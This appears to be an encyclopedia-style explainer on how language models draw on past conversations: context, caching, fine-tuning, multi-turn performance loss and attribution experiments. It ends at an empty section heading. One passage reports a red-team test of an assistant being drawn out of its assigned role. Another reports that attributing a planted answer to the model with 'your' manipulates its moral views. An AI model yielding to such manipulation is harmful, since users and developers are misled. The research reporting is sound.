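# Learning from an interaction versus reading its transcript in language models

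## What a language model keeps of a past conversation

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide to AI memory, explains that chatting with a model almost never changes it (Loomba and Leong, 2026). The application sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one, so people who use an assistant for weeks can easily come to think that the model learns from their conversations.

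A past conversation can influence a later one in three ways. The application can give the model the transcript, it can give the model notes written from the transcript, or a developer can train the model on the conversation, which changes the model itself. Researchers have delivered the same material in different ways to test whether these routes lead to the same behaviour, and whether it matters if the model produced its own side of the conversation or received a script somebody else wrote. To understand these experiments, readers need to know what a model can draw on when it answers.

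### Tokens, roles and the cache

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The context is the sequence of tokens a model receives when it produces its next output. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what it computes from that sequence. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed during ordinary use. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, likens the context to working memory and contrasts it with the far larger body of text used in training. Most of Anthropic's recent models accept up to a million tokens of context.

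A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence. A chat template creates this sequence from messages labeled "user" (the person), "assistant" (the model) or "system" (the developer's standing instructions). It writes the messages one after another, with special tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts openly available models, shows the same short chat formatted for two models built on the same base. One format puts marks around only the user's messages, while the other puts a speaker label before every message. According to the guide, these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong marks.

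Between turns the model retains nothing. OpenAI's documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so an application that wants a second turn has to send the first one again with the new message at the end. (Some services do the resending on their own servers.)

A cache often survives for a while. As a model processes each token, it computes intermediate results, called key-value states, which it uses when processing later tokens. Computing these states takes time and money, so providers store them and reuse them when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens. The model could recompute everything in the cache from the text, although the cache looks like memory. OpenAI notes that caching does not change how a model generates its output, and that a change early in a prompt prevents reuse from that point on.

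### Why an exact replay restores the same state

Write the tokens so far as x₁, …, xₜ and the weights as θ. The model then computes

P(next token) = f(x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

and nothing else enters the calculation. There is no term for when the tokens arrived, or for whether the model or a person chose them. The cached states are likewise a function of the tokens and the weights. Suppose a model takes part in a conversation on Monday, and on Friday somebody feeds the identical tokens to the same weights. The model arrives at the same intermediate states and the same probabilities that it had when Monday's conversation ended. Having taken part has left no trace beyond the transcript.

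Engineers routinely rely on this identity argument. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a proposal for a new model design, states that a system with only the text must replay it to rebuild the state, and that if an earlier token has changed, the system must recompute everything after that token.

The same probabilities can produce different words because chat services usually draw each token at random according to its probability. Always taking the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero, removes this source of variation, but answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace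 as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks. When Thinking Machines kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

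In a nearly direct test of the identity argument, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect at each step. They ran fixed token sequences through a small Qwen model twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The top-ranked token was the same in both solo runs at all 32,640 steps. Batching changed it at 62 steps (0.19%), and at each of those the two leading candidates had been almost tied.

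A single changed token can still change the rest of a long answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points at the usual low precision, and of zero at higher precision. So the identity argument holds in the mathematics and very nearly holds on real hardware. Thinking Machines point out that the order of additions can also depend on how many of the earlier tokens are already in the cache, so a state built token by token in a live conversation may differ in its last digits from one rebuilt from the transcript in a single pass. That difference is noise and carries no information about what it was like to be in the conversation.

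Identical text can still be split into different tokens, though. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), on the training of AI agents, describes a model that produced the word "having" as "h" plus "aving". When software converted the tokens to text and back, they became "hav" plus "ing". *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, names this problem "retokenization drift". It arises in everyday use because a common type of chat interface rebuilds the prompt from stored messages at every turn instead of reusing the original tokens, as *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes.

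Re-tokenizing a conversation's text usually does little damage. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026), it changed the tokens in about 4 to 5% of a small Qwen model's answers to school mathematics problems, and few tokens differed. LMSYS (2026), a research group that develops software for running models, warns that chat templates can do more harm because they may trim spaces or repackage earlier reasoning. Reapplying the template changed the text in four of six conversations constructed to test this.

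### One exchange and three ways to bring it back

In one example, a user asks whether 91 is a prime number, and the assistant wrongly replies, "Yes, 91 is prime," although 91 is 7 times 13. Later the user writes, "Please check that answer."

In an exact replay, the application sends the question, the reply and the new request with the same labels and tokens as in an uninterrupted conversation. The model therefore receives the same input and, by the identity argument, produces the same probabilities.

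If the reply's label changes from "assistant" to "user" and its wording stays the same, perhaps only one token in the sequence is different. The intermediate states before that token are unchanged, so a cache of them could still be used. Every intermediate state from the label onward can change, because each depends on all the tokens before it. The sequence now represents a person who asked a question, answered it and wants the answer checked. The mathematical content is the same, but the mistake is now attributed to the user instead of the assistant.

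In the third version, the application replaces both messages with a summary: "The user asked whether 91 is prime and was told that it is." Nearly all the tokens are new and at different positions. The summary is accurate, but it omits the division into turns, the exact wording, and who gave the answer. A summary of a longer conversation would also leave out facts, and a model could not recover them from the summary.

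### Form, authorship and storage

The identity argument implies that if two histories lead to different behaviour, beyond noise, then the tokens or the weights must have differed. In practice, these differences come from the form of the history, who wrote it and where it is stored.

Form is how the material appears in the context, for example as separate turns, one block of pasted text, or a summary. It can matter a good deal. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions and counted which one they followed. When an instruction came last, OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time if it was a real developer message, and 54 to 63% of the time if the same words were in a user message with a written label. But when the instruction came first, Qwen 3 models obeyed the real system message less often than the labelled text, though part of that may be due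 to tool descriptions, which the templates place in the same part of the prompt. Ordinary written labels also have strong effects. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% on a measure of context use when an assertion was labelled "Instruction:" and 11.4% when it was labelled "Example:".

A transcript copied from the screen may also omit tokens that the model had at the time, even if it includes the whole visible conversation. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the visible conversation leaves it out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, shows the software discarding this reasoning between the steps of a conversation; newer OpenAI models can receive it again. Anthropic's recent models keep it by default, while its older ones strip it out.

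Authorship is the exception, because f has no term for it. Developers can use this to write the opening of an assistant message and have the model continue it, as Hugging Face's guide explains. The tokens don't mark where the developer's text ends and the model's begins. If authorship has an effect while the weights stay fixed, it must be through something in the tokens. The role label is the obvious candidate. The wording is another, since a model tends to assign higher probability to its own sentences than to a stranger's.

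Some models can also keep hidden reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes models that can use this reasoning only if everything before it is unchanged and it came from certain Claude models. A turn from another company's model enters the history as plain text and tool calls. For these models, a history the model wrote itself can contain reasoning that one written by another model lacks, so an experiment that swaps the author may also unintentionally remove information.

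A conversation's history can be stored in the context, in notes or in the weights. Storing notes does not change the weights. The application writes facts, summaries or a user profile to a database, then later selects some of them and adds them to the context. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who asks for dinner suggestions, where the system adds an old note that the user cannot eat gluten. They also describe a failure in which the user asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user's allergy is gone. Compaction applies the same idea within one long conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. The model receives notes as tokens like any others, so the identity argument still applies, but a program has first selected what to write down and what to fetch.

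Fine-tuning is different in kind. The developer takes an existing model and adjusts its weights so that chosen text becomes more probable. In the simplest version, training lowers the quantity

L(θ) = −Σ mⱼ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁; θ)

in many small steps. The sum runs over the tokens of the transcript, and mⱼ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for the rest. Authorship returns here in a very concrete way. In *T1* (2026), on training agents that work at a computer's command line, only the tokens that the model itself generated count towards the update. What the computer sent back serves as context and nothing more. Afterwards the transcript can be thrown away. The new weights take part in every later answer, on any subject, and there is no one place in them where the conversation is kept. Context distillation is a variant that trains a model to answer without a given context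 as it would have answered with it.

A LoRA adapter does the same while training far fewer numbers, and it is easier to reverse. The model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width 8 holds about 65,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model, as long as the developer has not merged it into W.

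Online updates repeat such training while the model is in use, for instance after every conversation. The Monday-and-Friday example then no longer holds, because θ has changed by Friday. Replaying Monday's transcript shows how Friday's model responds to it, which may differ from how Monday's model responded.

### What a comparison has to hold constant

Testing whether the route matters requires changing the route and nothing else. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that learn from experience, keeps the later task fixed and varies what came before it. In one test, the agent has to solve a mystery by asking questions. It faces the same story in the same language twice, once without earlier records and once with the records of six earlier mysteries in its context. The records raised the score of one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, by 12.57 points out of 100; for the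 other four models, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The rules also allow stored memories and weight updates, though so far the team has tested only models with fixed weights. Before each new run, experimenters must reset whatever the agent has accumulated.

They also found that Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of new problems of the same type after an example that came with an explanation and code, but only 6% after an example that came with just the answer. A comparison between a transcript and a summary could therefore show a gap of that size simply because the summary omitted the method, which would not be evidence about summaries in general. To avoid this, the transcript and summary must contain the same information. The later question, starting weights and sampling settings must also match, and the experimenter needs to run the identical input more than once to measure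 how much the answers vary on their own.

A model trained on a conversation should also be compared with one given the same amount of training on unrelated conversations. Training alters a model even when the content is irrelevant, so a comparison with only the original model would not separate the effect of that conversation from the effect of training in general.

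## The same request spread over several turns or given at once

A user can write a complete request in one message, or start with a vague one and supply the details over the next few messages. The model's weights don't change, and by the last message its context contains the same facts either way, so comparing the two is one way to test whether it matters how the information arrives. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared them across 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. On average, scores were 39% lower when the details arrived over several turns.

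### Cutting an instruction into shards

The researchers took instructions from existing tests and split each one into "shards", short messages that carry one piece of information each. One instruction is a school maths problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the problem is to find how long he needs to reach 60. The first shard is only the question of how long it will take Jay to be ready for the fight. The other four contain the details about his sister, the hourly rate, the target and the melting. A language model proposed the shards, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand.

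The experiment had three conditions. In the full condition, the model receives the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it receives all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In the sharded condition, a second model (GPT-4o-mini) plays the user. It chooses the shard that best fits the conversation so far, rewords it as a chat message, and reveals at most one per turn. The model under test can reply however it likes and isn't told that more details are coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the shards run out, so on pass-or-fail tasks it can make several attempts, while the other conditions allow only one.

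The experiment used 600 instructions from six tasks and ran each one ten times per model and condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average in the full condition, scored as follows out of 100:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
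| Call the right software functions | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a school mathematics problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise about 20 documents with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The concatenated condition is the control. Cutting up and rewording an instruction could lose information, but that would lower the concatenated scores too, because they come from the same shards. Across all models, concatenated scores averaged 95% of full scores, so most of the loss must come from taking turns. (The researchers had already dropped instructions whose concatenated score fell below 80% of the full score, which makes the close match less surprising but the control no weaker.)

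"Taking turns" still combines three things: the user's information arrives in separate messages, the model replies before it has all the information, and those replies stay in the context. The kind of task also matters. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document two sentences at a time, the scores did not fall. A translated sentence usually remains correct when the next one arrives. In Jay's problem, however, learning about the melting changes the answer from three hours to five.

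In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, cutting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and cutting it into eight made little further difference.

### Lost ability or lost reliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it does them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues used the scores S from the ten runs of each instruction:

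aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Suppose a model's average over ten instructions falls from 90 to 60. If it now solves six instructions every time and the other four never, it has lost aptitude. If it solves nine of the ten in six or seven runs out of ten, it has lost reliability. The results were closer to a loss of reliability. Aptitude fell by 16% from the full to the sharded condition, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs for the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

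These measures are coarse on pass-or-fail tasks. A model that solves an instruction in six runs out of ten gets the maximum score for both aptitude and unreliability on it, so a drop from near-certain success to even odds shows up almost entirely as unreliability. The results do show that the models could still solve most of these problems in conversation, at least occasionally.

Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from token selection, reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition. In the sharded condition, unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Rounding can still change a token in an early reply, and that change can alter the rest of the conversation, including what the simulated user writes next.

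Models often answered too early. On the code and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first offered a complete answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but correct programs from sharded conversations were also 27% longer than correct programs from single messages, which suggests that early attempts affect the final answer. Models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, did about as badly as the others.

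### Repeating the request at the end

Repeating the details should fix the problem if the only cause is that they are scattered. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating them on four of the tasks. "Recap" adds a last user message that restates everything the user has said. "Snowball" restates all the earlier details at every turn.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
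|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Recap recovered about half the loss, but a real application cannot know which turn will be the last. Snowball is practical and recovered less.

In the recap condition, the last message contains the whole request, much as in the concatenated condition, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did there and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The wording differs slightly because the recap repeats the simulated user's phrasing, but the main difference is the conversation that comes before it. So a model can do worse because of what is already in the context, even when the latest message contains the complete request. The researchers therefore advise users to ask a struggling model to consolidate what they have told it, and to take the result to a new chat.

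### Newer models, and how much their own replies matter

The loss persists in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models. Spreading the request over several messages instead of giving it in one lowered scores, on a scale of 100, by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

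They then tested whether the models' own replies had caused the lower scores. They replayed the user's messages from 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, a small part of the roughly 19 points the models had lost on average.

The average effect is small, but it combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on function calling and lowered them by 13.3 on code, where an earlier draft is presumably often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did 14.9 points worse without its replies, while the other four models improved. On pass-or-fail tasks, about half of the failed conversations succeeded when the replies were removed, and 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these results would probably have changed in a rerun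 with the replies left in.

The shorter history did not cause the improvement. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points with the repeated word and by 6.9 with the single word.

They also examined Qwen3-14B's internal states. Replacing one reply tended to change the model's later intermediate states slightly more when it improved the final answer than when it had no effect on the answer. They found no internal sign that held across tasks.

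Training can close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a model to put off answering during the middle turns, then answer at the end as it would a single complete message. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on sharded requests from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training answers came only from the model's own behaviour on single messages, which supports the view that the model already had the ability.

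### Real conversations without the assistant's replies

Real users change the subject, ask for revisions and quote things back, which the sharded conversations hardly capture. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama) answered each user message from the second onwards, first with the full history and then with reduced versions of it. GPT-5 compared the answers in pairs. One of the researchers checked 80 of its quality verdicts and agreed with 74.

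Two of the reduced histories matched or nearly matched the full history on quality for three of the four models, with roughly an eighth of the context. One kept only the latest exchange, and the other kept all the user's messages but cut each reply to a single sentence. The one-sentence summaries also made the new answers about 25% shorter, because the models repeated less of what they had already written. Replacing each reply with a placeholder came close to the full history on quality for only one model. Deleting the user's earlier messages as well was worse for every model.

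The mix of user messages explains much of this. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that made sense on their own, such as a question about Python in the middle of a chat. For these, removing the model's earlier replies made little difference. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback ("Use Python instead of Java"), and 33.1% referred back to the earlier conversation without giving concrete feedback. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B did worse on both kinds of follow-up when the replies were removed. Many of these follow-ups could still be answered from the user's messages alone, but some clearly could not, as when one user asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working."

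Removing a model's earlier reply from the context helps when the reply contains something that no longer applies. One user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. With its earlier code in the context, the model copied over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. Without that code, it wrote a correct program. Huang and colleagues call this "context pollution". Using another model as the judge, they found it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies.

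To check whether length was the cause, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The errors disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judge was looking for errors carried over from earlier replies, and those replies had been removed. The test by Li and colleagues, which measured whether the final answer was right, is better evidence that content matters beyond length.

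The study's title is slightly misleading, because the replies in the main experiment came from the original chats, and so mostly from other models. In a second version, each model received its own replies. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with the replies than without them, but the DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models now did better without them. This change is hard to attribute to authorship alone, because the users wrote their follow-ups in response to the original replies, and those follow-ups may not have fitted the new ones.

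In one case, the assistant label was enough to make GPT-5.2 treat words it had never written as its own. After the researchers filled its side of the conversation with unrelated text, it apologised, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

Keeping the full history may reduce accuracy more in longer conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 100-turn dialogues, three models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10 to 14% with the full history and 82 to 86% with a verified summary of the current state. A verified summary presumably also keeps out the model's earlier mistakes, so this gap does not measure the effect of length alone.

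### What a visible transcript leaves out

On the snowball problem, a reasoning model might work out that Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, for a net gain of 12, and then show only "5 hours". Copying the visible conversation into a new chat would omit that calculation. The model could easily redo it, but in a long programming task, the missing text might include the approaches the model considered and why it rejected them. A copied conversation can also lack the developer's system message, search results, and notes that the application fetched from storage.

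When a transcript omits the model's reasoning, the model in the live conversation has more information than a new model reading the transcript only if the service keeps that reasoning between turns. If the service discards it, an otherwise complete transcript puts the new model in the same position as the live one.

The phone maker vivo tested how much a record of earlier steps helps an agent that operates a phone. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), adding summaries of earlier steps to the five most recent screens raised the share of completed tasks by 2.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison, adding the full reasoning and actions to those summaries raised it by 2.7 points. The gains cannot be added together because the two comparisons started from different baselines. The second comparison added the reasoning and the actions at the same time, so some or all of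 its gain could come from the actions.

Reasoning from earlier turns can also mislead a model. In the mathematics conversations Huang and colleagues examined, one model carried flawed reasoning through several rounds and finally declared the problem impossible.

### Native turns or pasted text

An application can send a complete history either as native turns, with the chat template's usual role markers, or as text pasted into one user message.

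*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compares native turns with a single user message on a test in which models call software tools over several turns. Three small Qwen models scored about 6 to 8% better with native turns, although both formats contained the same history, including reasoning and tool results. A likely reason is that their developers trained them to use tools in the native format. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a set of multi-turn questions that call for long factual answers, native turns also seemed to make models more cautious and wordier than one long prompt with the same history.

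In a small test that a developer describes in the blog post *in character*, GPT-4.1 stayed in role more often when the conversation history was pasted as text than when it was given as native turns. The model played Maya, a nursing recruiter, while an automated attacker tried to draw her into unrelated tasks. In one conversation, Maya had already given advice about neighbourhoods when the attacker asked her to draft a letter to a landlord. The developer froze the history at that point and ran the request 50 times in each format. Maya refused and stayed in her role 54% of the time with pasted text, but never with native turns. Three turns later, after she had made more concessions, she failed every time in both formats.

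The developer chose these turns from a conversation in which the native version had already failed, which probably exaggerates the difference. Across all the off-topic conversations, Maya stayed in role in five of nine with pasted text and four of nine with native turns. Still, a plausible explanation for the result is that native turns present the advice about neighbourhoods as something the assistant did, whereas pasted text presents it as part of a document the user supplied. Helping with the letter is consistent with having given that advice.

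## A model's own earlier answer and the same answer from someone else

When a model continues a conversation, the context normally contains its own earlier answers, labelled as its own. Researchers can separate the label from the authorship. They can show a model words it never wrote and tell it that it wrote them, or show it its own words under another name. By the identity argument, only the label and the wording can make a difference while the weights stay fixed. (Authorship can matter in another way once training changes the weights, as in on-policy training, where a model learns from its own current behaviour.)

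### A first answer shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the scores it gave the two options. They then sent the question again, with the model's first answer and advice from another model, and asked for a final answer.

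The researchers invented the adviser and its answer, which agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. They gave the adviser a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100%. In half of the conditions, the model could see its first answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" and told the model they had done so. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would still remember their first answer after it was hidden, while a language model would have no other record of it.

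Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer unless the advice contradicted it. When the advice contradicted its answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term psychologists use for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. It counts as a bias because the first answer came from the same weights and the same question, so it contains no new information about the city.

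Two other models also showed the effect. OpenAI's o1-preview changed 42.6% of hidden answers and 18.1% of visible ones. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones, but with contradicting advice the two rates were nearly the same (87.9% for hidden answers and 83.8% for visible ones).

GPT-4o gave way so often because of a second bias, which works against the first. Suppose a model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

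p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Under Bayes' rule, a model that is 90% confident in its answer should drop to about 79% and keep that answer when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time after disagreement from such an adviser, unless its initial confidence was at least 96%. Across all adviser accuracies, its confidence changed about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

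Gemma might have copied the visible answer without rereading the question. To check, the researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and showed it a wrong answer in place of its own. It changed 74.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones. They also tested whether the bias arose because Gemma relies more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in its weights. They listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything the model needed was in the context. Gemma still changed fewer visible answers (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%).

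### The same answer under another model's name

In a further control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the original answer came from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed its answer 31.3% of the time when the original answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference. They conclude that the model sticks to an original answer only if the answer is its own.

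Their supplementary material supports a narrower conclusion. All the prompt changes it lists are in the user's second message, where "your original answer" became an answer "provided by another LLM". The answer itself was apparently still the one Gemma had given, in the turn labelled as the model's. If so, the researchers removed the bias by attributing Gemma's own answer to another LLM. The label caused this effect, which was strong enough for a sentence from the user to outweigh the role marker.

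The new wording also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which might invite doubt, and a question about whether Gemma would change somebody else's answer. These changes could explain part of the difference. Still, Gemma gave the other model's answer less weight than a repeat of its own, which is hard to defend as good reasoning. The other model's answer deserves more weight because that model might have information about the city that Gemma lacks.

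### One word in the model's turn

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) looked inside models to see how one short answer affects the next. The experiment used 22 open models, the largest with about 73 billion weights. The questions were about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six yes-or-no questions for each, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Asking every pair of questions about the same thing in both orders gave 3,600 tests. In the main version, Armstrong used a system message to tell the model to answer as a member of the public taking an opinion survey.

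Armstrong asks the first question and then fills in the model's answer, once as Yes and once as No, so the two conversations differ by exactly one token. The second question follows. From the model's probabilities for the second answer, Armstrong computes the log-odds

ℓ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

and then the coupling between the two questions,

κ = ℓ(after a first answer of Yes) − ℓ(after a first answer of No)

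Suppose the model answers Yes to the second question 80% of the time after a first Yes, and 50% of the time after a first No. The log-odds are then 1.39 and 0, and the coupling is their difference, 1.39. A positive coupling means that a second Yes is more likely after a first Yes than after a first No, and a negative coupling means that it is less likely.

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers. Armstrong computes a question's commitment direction by taking the list at the answer token when the answer is Yes and subtracting the list when the answer is No. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model.

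To test whether the direction causes the coupling, Armstrong averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction g, of length 1, and ablated it. This means replacing the part of each internal state h that lies along g with its average value m in ordinary text:

h ← h − (h·g − m)g

Armstrong ablated the direction at every token, across the band of layers where later tokens take in information from the first answer. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests), ablating a random direction left 75% to 106% of it.

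Armstrong concludes that the shared direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as its earlier answer. A gentler version of the ablation, which left the first token of the text alone, barely affected how well most models predicted ordinary text. But Qwen3-4B then gave the same answer as before the ablation to only 66% of questions asked with no earlier answer in the context.

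"Commitment" may also suggest more consistency than there is. In one version of Qwen3-4B, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in only 12% of pairs when the system message asked for a survey respondent, but in 81% when it asked for a helpful assistant. Some negative coupling makes sense, because someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby, but the questions were the same under both system messages. Instruction tuning seems to contribute to these reversals. In all three pairs of models that Armstrong could compare before and after tuning, the direction had a negative effect on the answers to more questions after tuning.

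Armstrong wrote every first answer and always placed it in the model's turn. The experiment therefore shows how a word in that position affects later answers, but not how having chosen the word affects them. It also doesn't show whether the model's turn has a special effect, because Armstrong never put the same word in the user's turn. Armstrong cautions that answers a model generates itself might work differently. The identity argument rules this out for a single token from the same model, but the average effect could still differ. Armstrong tested both answers to every question, whereas a model would seldom generate Yes when No is much more likely.

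### A view the model never held

If the label saying who gave an answer matters, it should affect the model even when it is false. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Eight models answered each on a seven-point scale. Wang and Koch then asked again and added a made-up earlier answer, one of the six points the model had not chosen. They attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it now gave the made-up answer a higher probability than its original choice.

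| Model | Planted as the model's own (%) | As the user's (%) | As another AI's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 44.1 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Phi-4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3 | 14.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

All eight models moved to the planted answer more often when it was labeled with their own name than with another AI's. The effect was large in the first three, which Wang and Koch call the older models, and much smaller in most of the other five. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 74 points for GPT-4o and 5 points for GPT-5.4. Wang and Koch suggest that training against sycophancy may have weakened the effect.

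Age is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from late 2025, and Wang and Koch count Phi-4 as an older model elsewhere in the same work. They acknowledge they cannot separate a model's age from its ability. Qwen-3.7-Max, one of the newest models they tested, still has a gap of 27 points.

The sentence that presented the planted answer as the model's own began "Note that your previous answer was". Using 20 of the dilemmas and four models, Wang and Koch tested whether "Note that" or "your" raised commitment. Across the four models together, removing "your" significantly lowered commitment, but removing "Note that" did not. GPT-4o, however, needed both, committing 80.6% of the time with the full phrase, 24.2% with only "your" and 13.3% with only "Note that". For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded similarly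 to every version. The word "your" can therefore make some models adopt a moral view they did not hold, which offers an easy way to manipulate them.

Wang and Koch also tested whether the planted views survive an objection. After each planted answer, they sent a second request that repeated the dilemma and the planted line and added an argument for the model's original choice. In the cases where the planted answer had won, seven of the models still favoured it 26 to 47% of the time, and Qwen-2.5 did so 86% of the time. Who had supposedly given the answer no longer made a clear difference. They interpret this as a model defending a position because it committed to it a round earlier. But they describe the second request as independent of the first, so the model had no record of having committed to anything. The repeated line kept some of its influence. They also selected cases in which that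 line had already worked once, which made it more likely to work again.

### An argument the model did write

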